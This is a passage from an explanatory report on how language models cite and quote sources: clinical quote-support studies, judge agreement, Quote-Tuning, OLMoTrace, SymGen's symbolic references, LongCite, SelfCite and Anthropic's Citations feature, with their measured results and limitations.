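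GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest score, 13.2%. It tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation could cover up to five earlier claims instead of one, the share of its claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%, but the reader would then have to work out which quote belongs to which claim.

Model size alone doesn't determine the rate. GPT-5 mini had the highest, at 78.3%, while Claude Sonnet 5, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 stayed below 40% despite being much better at quoting than GPT-4.1 mini. The ranking also wasn't due to chance in one run. When the researchers repeated the whole test twice, Claude Opus 5 reached 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 reached 81.3% and 78.5%.

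### How far to trust the judge

The drop from 98% to 37% depends on a model's verdicts, so two of the study's authors checked a sample. Without seeing the verdicts, each of them labelled 70 claims and their quotes as fully supported, partly supported or neither. One author agreed with the judge on 64 of the 70, or 91.4%. Two raters would agree on some cases by luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

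κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Here it is 39.6%, so κ = (0.914 − 0.396) ÷ (1 − 0.396) ≈ 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The other author's kappa with the judge was 0.81, and the two authors' kappa with each other was 0.85. On this sample, the judge model agreed with the authors about as well as they agreed with each other.

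Whenever an author and the judge disagreed, the author had given the claim more credit. Of the 30 claims that the judge considered partly supported, one author considered four fully supported, and the other five. If the same proportions held for Claude Opus 5's 399 partly supported claims, its certified claim rate would be about 45% to 47%, rather than 37%. Thirty claims from a mixture of models are too few for a proper correction, but 37% may well be somewhat low.

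The researchers also tried two other judges. With the original judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, 37.8% of Claude Opus 5's claims with a verbatim quote were rated fully supported, compared with 76.9% of GPT-5.4's. The figures were 38.9% and 76.3% with GPT-5 mini, and 29.6% and 64.1% with xAI's Grok 4.3. The rates depend on the judge, but the gap between the two models was at least 34 points with all three.

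DeepSeek V4 Flash was one of the fourteen models tested in this study, and it also chose the sections, found the claims, judged the support and searched for missing evidence. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that it favoured its own answers when judging them, but they couldn't rule out that its work in the earlier stages affected its score.

Model judges can do much worse. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini check claims against European heart guidelines, then reviewed all 606 cases in which it had marked a claim as refuted. Only 284 of these (47%) were real errors in the answer. In 235 cases, GPT-4.1 mini had wrongly rejected the claim. A second model agreed with it only moderately (kappa 0.505). GPT-4.1 mini had a harder task than Zhang and colleagues' judge, because it had to decide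 from up to five retrieved passages that might not address the claim. Comparing a sentence with a short quote is easier for a model, and presumably also for a nurse, who does the judge's job when she checks a system's answer against its quotes.

### Details that the quote lacks

One of Claude Opus 5's answers recommends telling a pregnant patient about low-dose aspirin, 81 mg a day from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous blood pressure disorder. The guideline quote given as evidence covers the counselling, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week start. A nurse who compares the claim with the quote can see this gap, but she has to open the guideline to find out whether the starting time is right.

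Zhang and colleagues call this an unsupported addition. Across the fourteen models, such additions account for 87% of the claims that fell short of full support. In another example, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, recommended two statins for high-risk patients. Its answer includes a dose range for each drug and a cholesterol reduction of at least 50%, but the quote names the drugs without the doses or the percentage.

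In the rarer failures, the quote does address the point and the claim exaggerates it:

- In strength inflation, a treatment that the guideline calls reasonable becomes one that the patient should have. Claude Opus 5 did this 40 times.
- In scope inflation, a recommendation for people with diabetes becomes a recommendation for everyone. Claude Opus 5 did this nine times.
- In a causal upgrade, an association becomes a cause. Claude Opus 5 did this five times.

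A hurried reader may find these harder to spot than a missing number, because the claim and the quote use nearly the same words. The judge found only two outright contradictions among about 7,000 claims with verbatim quotes.

Long sentences contain more details that need support, and Claude Opus 5 writes long sentences. About half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But it also did worse on claims of similar length:

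| Length of claim | Claude Opus 5, fully supported | GPT-5.4, fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 words | 59.3% | 81.0% |
| 25 to 34 words | 42.6% | 76.4% |
| 35 words or more | 28.1% | 72.1% |

If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of claim lengths as GPT-5.4, with its own success rate at each length, about 45% of its quoted claims would have been fully supported instead of 38%. That would close only about 7 points of the 39-point gap between the two models. Claude Opus 5 also quoted slightly more text per claim than GPT-5.4 (about 285 characters, compared with 260), so the difference seems to come mostly from which passages it picked.

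The prompt was part of the problem, since it asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage". Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a prompt asking for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". Among claims with verbatim quotes, the share with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average, and the quotes became about 27% longer. Claude Opus 5's certified claim rate rose from 37.1% to 54.0%, although it had reached 43% in both repeat runs with the old prompt. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 75.6% to 88.2%. GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 13.2% to 8.3% because it attached citations to fewer of its claims.

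An easier way to raise the score is to leave details out. The aspirin claim would have passed without the words about 12 weeks, but the nurse would have had a less useful answer, and the certified claim rate doesn't measure that loss.

### Supported claims that are wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured support and did not assess whether the advice was correct, complete or safe. One of the guidelines they used dates from 2019, and an exact quote from it would pass even if later research had changed the advice. Like GopherCite's raters, the judge is never shown the text around a quote, so it can't detect quotes taken out of context.

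In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) gave three models the abstracts of 200 cancer trials. The models had to decide whether each trial accepted patients with localized cancer, patients whose cancer had spread, or both, and copy out a supporting quote. In seven trials, the abstract mentioned only cancer that had spread, but the full paper showed that patients with localized cancer could also join, so even an accurate quote from the abstract would support the wrong answer.

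Even so, checking whether the quotes supported the answers removed many errors in this study. Windisch and colleagues scored the models' accuracy with macro F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.78 on all the answers it gave and 0.77 on those with an exact quote, so exact copying was almost no indication that an answer was right. When the researchers kept only the answers whose quotes a model judge accepted as evidence, the score rose to between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on the judge, but this meant discarding roughly 30% of the answers.

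Asking for a quote can also change the answer. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to quote, the share of trials it classified correctly fell from 78.5% to 72.5%. The other two models showed no clear change.

### Copying is easier than choosing

After its first round of extra training, GopherCite copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time. Four years later, eleven of the fourteen models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave verbatim quotes for more than 90% of their claims, with only a prompt telling them to. *Interaction-finder* (Chapman and Lassmann, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to collect about 200,000 quotes from biology papers, and software located 98% of them in the sources, though it accepted quotes that were only 80% similar to the original.

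Small models still copy text unreliably. On one of Chapman and Lassmann's topics, the software rejected 13% of the quotes from GPT-5 nano, 2% from GPT-5 mini and 1% from GPT-5. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) found that two open models with 8 and 12 billion parameters often changed a few words. Constrained quoting, as in GopherCite, prevents these changes but doesn't ensure that the model chooses the right passage. On biomedical questions with known evidence passages, Yeginbergen and colleagues scored the overlap between the models' quotes and those passages from 0 to 100. Constrained quoting raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 6 to 17 but lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's score from 29 to 21.

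Larger models have the same trouble choosing evidence. In the cancer trial study, nearly all of the three models' quotes were exact, but the model judges accepted only 48% to 79% of the answers as supported by their quotes. It's hard to tell whether models have become better at choosing evidence since 2022, because GopherCite's best scores came from questions with short factual answers and relied on reranking. A clinical sentence that gives a drug, a dose, a starting date and a type of patient needs more evidence than a short factual answer, such as the number of times Lake Placid has hosted the Olympics.

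For clinical guidelines, at least, much of the missing evidence is in text that the model has already received. Before showing an answer, a system could run Zhang and colleagues' search and add any supporting passage it finds, or delete the detail if it finds none. Zhang and colleagues used the search only to measure the problem, and they did not test whether nurses would still read the quotes if there were three under every sentence.

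## Matching answers against training data

The systems described so far put source text in the model's input before it answers. With Quote-Tuning and OLMoTrace, the model instead answers from what it learned in training, and software then searches a corpus (a large collection of text) for the answer's wording. Quote-Tuning, from Johns Hopkins University, trains a model so that more of its wording matches a trusted corpus. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), leaves the model unchanged and shows the user which training documents contain the same words.

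### Testing whether a corpus contains a string

Quote-Tuning has to look up millions of short strings in Wikipedia, so it needs a faster method than searching the full text. It uses a tool from *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) that is built on a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a string, the software uses several fixed formulas to convert it into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test a string, it calculates the positions again and checks the bits. If any of them is 0, the string is definitely not in the corpus. If all of them are 1, the string is probably there, but other strings may have set the same bits.

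Marone and Van Durme built a filter that checks whether a string appears in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text, and responds within milliseconds. It gives a false match for about one in 1,000 strings that are not in the Pile. The filter is small because it doesn't store the text, which also means that it can't show which document contains a match.

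Short strings match too easily to identify a source. In a large part of the Pile, 79% of 10-character strings also appeared elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. Marone and Van Durme chose to match 50-character strings, while Quote-Tuning uses 25 characters, about four or five words.

### Training a model to quote from memory

In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) turn these lookups into a score for each answer. They took the formula from *According to* (2023), a study of prompts that ask for quotes:

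quoting score = the answer's 25-character strings that appear in the corpus ÷ all its 25-character strings

An answer of 100 characters contains 76 25-character strings, one starting at each of the first 76 characters. If the answer copies a Wikipedia sentence but gets one digit near the middle wrong, 25 of the strings contain that digit. The other 51 still match, so the false answer scores 67%.

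Quote-Tuning uses the score to create training examples without human raters:

1. The model writes several answers to each of 20,000 questions from Natural Questions.
2. A program scores the answers against the Wikipedia text in the Pile.
3. The program looks for two answers whose scores differ by more than a set amount and whose lengths differ by less than 10%. It labels the higher-scoring answer "preferred" and the other "rejected". If several pairs qualify, it keeps the one with the highest average score, and if none does, it drops the question.
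4. Training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The last step uses a method called direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected))])

P is the probability the model in training gives an answer, and P₀ is the probability the original model gave it. σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains more probability than the rejected one, relative to the original model. GopherCite's reward model learned from human judgments of whether a quote supported an answer, but Quote-Tuning's loss does not depend on whether an answer is supported or true.

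Zhang and colleagues tested four models on Natural Questions before and after tuning. They also measured how much each answer's wording overlapped with a reference answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Quoting score | Overlap with reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 → 54.5 | 22.4 → 24.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 33.0 → 43.0 | 22.5 → 25.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.0 → 44.9 | 21.4 → 24.4 |
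| Starling 7B | 33.8 → 44.4 | 22.7 → 23.8 |

Asking Llama 2 to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised its quoting score to only 36.2%. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers from the original model raised the score to 50.4% but took much more computation. The largest gain was on a different task, continuing Wikipedia passages, where the basic Llama 2 model's score rose from 25.7% to 59.2%.

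The researchers use the overlap to measure how adequate an answer is, but the reference answers to Natural Questions come from Wikipedia, so a model that uses more of Wikipedia's wording may score higher without being more correct. When they tested the tuned Llama 2 on ELI5, whose reference answers come from Reddit, its quoting score rose from 26.8% to 41.4%, but its overlap fell slightly, from 18.8% to 18.3%.

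The results on TruthfulQA are better evidence of a gain in accuracy. Quote-Tuning raised the share of Llama 2's answers that were both truthful and informative from 46.6% to 51.5%, as scored by judge models trained on human ratings. GopherCite showed no clear improvement on this measure, but it quoted whatever pages Google returned, whereas Quote-Tuning rewards only wording from Wikipedia. The share of Llama 2's answers that were informative fell slightly after tuning, from 92.0% to 89.5%, which the researchers attribute to the model declining to answer more often.

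In one of their examples, the models were asked who has won the most MVP awards in the NBA. The original Llama 2 answered LeBron James "with 4 championships", followed by Bill Russell with five MVP awards. The tuned model answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, "who has won the award a record six times", and its quoting score was 60.6%, compared with 3.9% for the original. Wikipedia's sentence is "Kareem Abdul-Jabbar won the award a record six times." The tuned model's answer matches it from "won" onwards, but "who has" separates those words from the name, so they would still have matched if the model had named LeBron James.

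### How OLMoTrace finds training documents

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that also shows where the matching text is. Ai2 publishes all the training data of its OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, this comes to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. After the model has answered, OLMoTrace takes five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match has to consist of whole words and can't run past the end of a sentence.
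2. It keeps the least common matches, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. To estimate how common a match is, it multiplies together the frequencies of the match's tokens, so long matches and rare words are favoured.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches, and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the user's question and the whole answer. It highlights the matches in the answer, with stronger colours for more relevant documents.

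The user can click on a highlight to see its documents, read about 500 tokens of context and, for most web pages, find the original address.

The first step is fast because Ai2 sorted the data in advance. Its index, a suffix array, lists every position in the training text, sorted by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the software finds where the answer's text from that word onward would fall in the list. The text at one of the two neighbouring positions must begin with the longest match. Each lookup takes only about 40 steps because each step halves the part of the list left to search. On 98 real conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and their documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

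Liu and colleagues had an expert rate documents from an early version of the tool for relevance, on a scale of 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o rated the same results somewhat lower (1.73 and 1.28), and the researchers then used its ratings to adjust the tool's settings. In the final version, GPT-4o's averages were 1.82 and 1.50, and it gave 63.3% of the top documents a 2 or a 3. The other 36.7% scored lower because they were on a different or broader topic. The scale measures only topic, so a document that contradicts the answer could score 3.

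Ai2's press release presents OLMoTrace as a way to fact-check answers, but the paper warns users not to treat the documents it shows as supporting evidence or citations. In the paper's example, an answer claims that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool shows pages that contain the same words. The highlight only helps a user find these pages. She can check the claim by reading one of them and considering whether its publisher is reliable.

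### A sentence that matches and is wrong

Suppose a user asks whether Marsh Street Bridge, in an invented town, is still open. It is, but the model answers: "Marsh Street Bridge no longer exists. The bridge closed to traffic in 1974 and collapsed two years later." The second sentence appears word for word in the training data, in an article about Mill Lane Bridge.

If nothing else matches, 43 of the answer's 81 strings are in the corpus, for a quoting score of 53%, close to the tuned Llama 2's average. A user who sees only that the second sentence is in Wikipedia would probably trust it more, and the filter can't direct her to the article. With OLMoTrace, she can open the article and see that it's about another bridge. She has to open it because the highlighted sentence doesn't name the bridge. OLMoTrace's matches never continue from one sentence into the next, so no match could confirm which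 bridge the second sentence is about.

Context can also reverse the meaning. The article might have introduced the same sentence with "A local legend has it as follows."

### What a match shows about where a claim came from

Short matches often occur by chance. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, rebuilt OLMoTrace's matching procedure and applied it to three open models, including OLMo 3 32B. Sentences that were not in the training data still contained matches to it, averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens and reaching 49 at most, so the researchers counted a match as long only if it had at least 50 tokens. When they prompted the models with ordinary sentences, between 0.4% and 2.8% of the outputs contained a long match. The models had no chat training, so the rates for chatbots may differ, but most highlights in an ordinary answer are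 probably short.

Even a long match may not identify the document that the model learned from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the passages. Some of these had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. For these passages, a tool that showed one of the deleted copies as the source would have shown a document that wasn't necessary for the model to produce the text.

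A training document can also influence an answer even if they share no wording. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) compared ordinary text search with a method that estimates how much each training passage affected a model's prediction. Text search was better at finding passages that state the relevant fact, while the influence estimates were better at finding passages that affected the prediction. These two sets of passages became more alike as models grew and trained on more text.

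Exact matching misses paraphrases, so a missing match doesn't show that the model made something up. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name broke up a match. In snippets longer than about 15 tokens, the remaining fragments were so common that the true source no longer ranked first.

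### Access to the training data

OLMoTrace works only if its operator has the model's full training data, which most developers don't publish. The operator also needs enough computing power to index the data, which took Barmina and colleagues 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours for OLMo 3. Outsiders who have only the model can try to infer from its behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. But Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that such tests can't normally provide proof. To know how often a test gives a false alarm, researchers would need to run it on the same model trained without the text, and retraining a large model is too expensive.

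Quote-Tuning needs only the corpus that its developers want the model to quote. Meta hasn't published Llama 2's training data, and the Johns Hopkins researchers presumed that it included Wikipedia. A match with Wikipedia helps someone check a claim whether or not the model learned the claim there. It may be more useful than a match with the actual training data, which includes fan fiction and unreliable websites.

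Marone and Van Durme suggest that developers who won't publish their training data, for systems such as ChatGPT, could publish a Bloom filter of it, because the filter doesn't reveal the text directly. The developers of the coding model *StarCoder* (2023) used a 26 GB filter for a code editor extension that let programmers quickly check whether generated code overlapped with the training data. They also provided a full search index for finding the source.

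Developers also have reason to discourage models from quoting from memory, because the quotes can contain private information or copyrighted text. *ParaPO* (2025) trains models to repeat less of their training data word for word. The Quote-Tuning paper recommends rewarding only quotes from trusted public sources.

### Later work on quoting from memory

*Tree-of-Quote Prompting Improves Factuality and Attribution in Multi-Hop and Medical Reasoning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no extra training, so it also works with closed models. In the paper, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's chat model split a question into smaller ones and answer each with a quote, supposedly from Wikipedia or the medical database PubMed. If a quote's score is too low, the model tries again. On one set of reasoning questions, the average score was 0.725, compared with 0.369 for an earlier method that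 doesn't check its quotes.

People then searched for 62 of the quotes. They found 51 in Wikipedia or PubMed and 10 elsewhere online, but found no match for the other one. The result is encouraging, but Xu and colleagues describe the quotes as "non-verbatim", so some of the 51 may not be exact. The method also takes about twice as much time and text as ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models to name their sources from memory instead of quoting them. Earlier studies had found that models without this training invented as many as 91.4% of their references. The researchers gave each training document a unique title and generated extra examples that linked facts to titles in both directions. Software limits the model's citations to titles that exist, much as GopherCite's software allowed only real quotes. The extra examples raised citation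 precision by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with only adding the title at the end of each document. The model can still choose the wrong title, and readers have to find the relevant passage themselves.

All these methods depend on what the model has memorized. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on subjects from Wikipedia, and the models recalled only about half of the subjects. A system would have to retrieve the Wikipedia page for the other half.

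## SymGen and citation interfaces that copy the source text

A model that has the right document in its input can still miscopy it. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a proposal for checking the figures in models' answers, notes that models sometimes cite the right dataset but give the wrong number. For example, a model might give the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 6% when the World Bank's published figure is 5.7%.

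GopherCite's software prevented miscopying by blocking tokens that didn't match the source while the model wrote its quote. In a simpler design, the model writes only a pointer, such as the name of a table cell or the number of a sentence, and ordinary software looks up the pointer and copies the text or number into the answer. This prevents misquoting, although the model can still point to the wrong cell or sentence.

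### From a table to a sentence

In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), most of them at MIT, applied this design to tables. Their system, SymGen, works with existing models and needs only a prompt, sometimes with an example or two.

The user first supplies the data in a format that gives every value a name. The table of clinics from the start of this report would look like this in JSON, a common format for structured data:

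```
{"ashgrove":  {"registered": 640,  "eligible": 515, "vaccinated": 412},
 "millbrook": {"registered": 1000, "eligible": 900, "vaccinated": 657}}
```

The prompt tells the model to write the name of a field, in double curly brackets, wherever it would otherwise copy a value. The model might then write:

```
Ashgrove vaccinated {{ ashgrove.vaccinated }} of its
{{ ashgrove.eligible }} eligible patients.
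```

A program called a renderer replaces each reference with the value of that field, which gives "Ashgrove vaccinated 412 of its 515 eligible patients." The interface highlights 412 and 515. When the health official moves her cursor over 515, the interface labels it as Ashgrove's number of eligible patients and highlights its cell in the table next to the text.

The double brackets come from Jinja, a language that programmers use to write templates for web pages. The researchers think models can write Jinja with little help because their training data contains many such templates. Jinja also allows calculations, so the model can write `{{ ashgrove.vaccinated + millbrook.vaccinated }}` and the renderer will insert the sum, 1,069.

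### A valid reference to the wrong field

Suppose the model writes `ashgrove.registered` instead of `ashgrove.eligible`. The field exists, so the renderer inserts its value without an error message, producing "Ashgrove vaccinated 412 of its 640 eligible patients." This sentence is false but looks as trustworthy as the correct one. The official can catch the mistake by moving her cursor over 640 and reading the label, "registered patients". If the model had misspelled the field's name instead, the sentence would have contained "undefined", which she would notice immediately.

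So the renderer guarantees that a copied value comes from an existing field and matches it exactly. It doesn't guarantee that the model chose the right field, and it doesn't control the words around the value. For example, the model could falsely state, without using a reference, that Ashgrove vaccinated more people than Millbrook.

A biography that GPT-4 wrote for the paper, using data about an invented German philosopher named Helmut Kaiser, has several of these problems. Where the biography should name his university, GPT-4 referred to the field for his own name, so the text reads "He studied at Helmut Kaiser". It wrote his awards as ordinary text instead of referring to their field, so the interface can't highlight them. It also referred to the field for his native language, which mistakenly contains "Germany", and the renderer copied the mistake into the biography.

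When GPT-4 wrote about Kaiser without references, it silently changed "Germany" to "German". That helped here, but similar changes can be dangerous. *Proof-Carrying Numbers* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dose, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different one. A renderer never makes such changes, so readers can trace an odd value to the data.

### How references affect the writing

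Torroba Hennigen and colleagues wanted SymGen's text to be about as good as the same models' ordinary text. They tested a direct version, in which the model writes references from the start, and an indirect version, in which it first writes ordinary text and then rewrites it with references. The indirect version takes roughly twice as many tokens.

The researchers scored 364 biographies of invented people and summaries of 100 basketball games with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text. They also asked 32 questions about companies' finances, such as which of two companies has the larger market value, and one researcher judged the answers. The results below are for GPT-4, with two examples in the prompt for the biographies, one for the basketball summaries and none for the financial questions.

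| Test | Ordinary text | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies (BLEU) | 32.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Basketball summaries (BLEU) | 9.1 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Acceptable financial answers | 30 of 32 | 28 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

Using references seems to have lowered the quality of GPT-4's output only slightly, though BLEU measures similar wording rather than accuracy. The weaker GPT-3.5 did much worse with references on the financial questions, where its acceptable answers fell from 30 to 21. It would list references to the numbers it had to compare and then pick the wrong one as the largest. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to identify the highest value correctly when it has written field names instead of numbers.

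Some references also failed to render. In the biographies and basketball summaries, up to 4% of the texts contained at least one "undefined", depending on the model and prompt. In one set of summaries, syntax errors made 2% of the texts entirely unavailable. These failures are annoying but don't mislead readers.

Three of the researchers checked whether the references in 20 basketball summaries from each model led to the right field. They judged 99.77% of GPT-3.5's references and 99.52% of GPT-4's to be correct. For comparison, they had a program search the finished text for every value in the data and link each match to its field. Only 35.4% of its links were correct for GPT-3.5's summaries and 46.1% for GPT-4's. The data for a game has about 644 fields on average, so a number such as 7 may appear in dozens of them, and a search can't determine which field the sentence is about.

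At an accuracy rate of 99.52%, a summary with 40 references would have about a one in six chance of containing at least one wrong reference, assuming errors are independent. The rate covers only the references, not the words around them.

### The user study

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to check basketball summaries against the game's statistics. They first confirmed that five summaries GPT-4 had written with the indirect version were correct. They then made three faulty copies of each summary, replacing one reference in each copy with another whose value differed by no more than 2.

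In a practice example, the text gives Stephen Curry 38 points when he scored 37. A participant who hovered over 38 would see that the number was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

Each participant checked four summaries, two with highlights and labels and two as plain text. Each summary had a 50% chance of being faulty. A timer ran until the participant decided whether the summary matched the table, and correct decisions earned a reward.

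| | With highlights | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 1.98 minutes | 2.50 minutes |
| Confidence in the decision (1 to 5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Ease of deciding (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.63 |

Participants were about 20% faster with the highlights, saving 31 seconds per summary. They were no more likely to find the errors, even though every error was a reference to the wrong field, which the labels show. Their confidence still rose slightly, and 83% agreed that the highlights had made the task easier.

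The MIT EECS article *Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses* presents unhighlighted text as needing more attention. The study planted no errors in that text, so it didn't test whether readers check it more closely. Readers might instead assume that a sentence full of highlighted numbers is correct. The article also warns that a person may not notice when the model cites the wrong variable. Separate experiments are needed to learn how readers behave with other kinds of citation.

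### Numbered sentences

SymGen needs data with a name for every value, which most documents don't have. For prose, software can split a document into sentences and number them. Suppose that the health authority's report contains these two:

- **41.** Of 515 eligible patients at Ashgrove, 412 received the vaccine (80%).
- **42.** At Millbrook, 657 of 900 eligible patients received it (73%).

The model writes, "Ashgrove had the higher rate, by 7 percentage points [41-42]." The software replaces the pointer with a link that displays the two sentences exactly as they appear in the report. If the model writes [42] instead, the official sees an accurate quote that supports only half of the comparison. The model could also point to the wrong winter's figures.

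Unlike SymGen, this design prevents copying errors only in the quoted evidence. The model writes the answer itself, including the number 7, so it could write 9 instead even when the quote is exact.

In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained models to write pointers to whole sentences in documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Earlier systems often cited fixed-length blocks, which could begin or end mid-sentence. Pointing to whole sentences avoids this and leaves the user less to read.

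The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the model GLM-4 to create the training examples:

1. GLM-4 reads a document, then writes a question about it and an answer.
2. A search tool uses each sentence of the answer to find related blocks of 128 tokens in the document.
3. GLM-4 divides the answer into statements and cites the relevant blocks for each one.
4. The software adds the neighbouring text to each cited block, and GLM-4 picks out the sentences that support the statement.
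5. The software discards the example if fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

This produced 44,600 examples, which the researchers used to train two open models with 8 and 9 billion parameters.

They built a test, LongBench-Cite, from existing sets of questions about long documents in English and Chinese. GPT-4o judges the citations. For recall, a statement gets 1 point if its citations fully support it and 0.5 if they support part of it. Statements that need no citation, such as "In summary", also get 1 point. For precision, a citation counts if it supports at least part of the statement. Both scores are therefore more lenient than the ones defined earlier in this report. The test combines them into a single number:

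F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An answer with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. That is below their average of 75% because F1 gives more weight to the lower score.

LongCite's 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o when prompted to give pointers. GPT-4o cited about 220 tokens at a time, or roughly six sentences, while the LongCite model cited 85. Longer citations are more likely to contain the evidence, but readers have to search through more text to find it.

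Writing pointers sometimes made the answers worse. When GPT-4o had to add them as it wrote, its correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 out of 100, though Claude 3 Sonnet's barely changed. LongCite's 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.7, versus 67.6 for a model the researchers trained on the same questions and answers without citations. They think learning to cite taught the model to find evidence and to use more of the document.

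The researchers also rated the citations in 150 answers themselves. Their ratings agreed with GPT-4o's only moderately on recall (kappa 0.544) and somewhat better on precision (0.655). The 8-billion-parameter model's F1 on these questions was 82.6 by their ratings and 67.4 by GPT-4o's. One reason for the gap is that copied sentences often contain words like "he" or "our method", whose meaning depends on an earlier sentence, and GPT-4o's input included only the cited sentences. A user who sees only the copied sentence has the same problem, and an interface can help by showing some of the surrounding text.

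### Choosing better sentences

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improved LongCite's pointers without human ratings or a judge model. For each statement, the model proposes up to ten different pointers. The software then calculates how likely the model would be to write the statement if it had only the cited sentences, and how likely if it had everything except those sentences:

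reward = log P(statement | only the cited sentences) − log P(statement | the document without them)

A pointer gets a high reward if the model can produce the statement from the cited sentences alone and has difficulty producing it without them. In one example, a statement about privacy law draws on sentences 302, 303 and 306 of a government report. The model's first pointer left out sentence 302 and included the irrelevant sentence 305, and it received a reward of 0.547. The software chose the correct pointer because it scored higher, at 0.578.

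Choosing pointers this way raised the average F1 from 73.8 to 77.5. The 73.8 comes from Chuang and colleagues' own run of LongCite's 8-billion-parameter model. Training the model to prefer the chosen pointers, and then choosing among its new proposals, raised the average F1 to 79.1.

### Anthropic's Citations feature

Developers who wanted exact quotes in their products used to build this kind of system themselves. Software developer Simon Willison points to Matt Yeung's "Deterministic Quoting", in which software copies every quotation from the source document, and notes that it takes complicated prompts and code to build. In 2025, Anthropic added a similar function to the developer interface for its Claude models.

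According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, the developer sends one or more documents with a question and turns citations on. The software splits plain text and PDFs into sentences, but developers can also divide a document themselves, for example into list entries. Claude writes its citations in a standard internal format, and the software converts them into the quoted text and its location.

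In Anthropic's example, the document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." Claude's answer is split into pieces, one of which is "the grass is green". That piece comes with the quote "The grass is green." and the character positions 0 to 20, which a developer's program can use to highlight the sentence in the original. For a PDF, the software returns page numbers instead of character positions.

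The feature doesn't cite images, so a scanned report without extractable text gets no citations. For other PDFs, the software extracts the text first and quotes from that, so a quote would repeat any extraction error. Developers can also add a title and background information that Claude reads but can't cite. If the year of the clinic report appeared only there, Claude could use it in an answer but couldn't cite its source.

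A claim may also have no citation. When a developer asks Claude to extract a list of values from a document, Anthropic advises checking that each value has a citation, because the software doesn't guarantee it. If the developer asks for only JSON, Claude may give few citations or none.

Anthropic makes stronger claims elsewhere. In an earlier version of the documentation, it described the pointers as "guaranteed" to be valid, which follows from the design, and claimed that the feature was significantly more likely than prompting alone to cite the most relevant quotes. In a tutorial for developers, Anthropic reports higher recall and precision than prompting in its own tests. Neither page gives figures for these comparisons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic (2025) promised references to the exact passages that Claude "uses" to generate its responses. This is a claim about faithfulness,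 and a valid pointer doesn't prove that Claude used the passage it cites.

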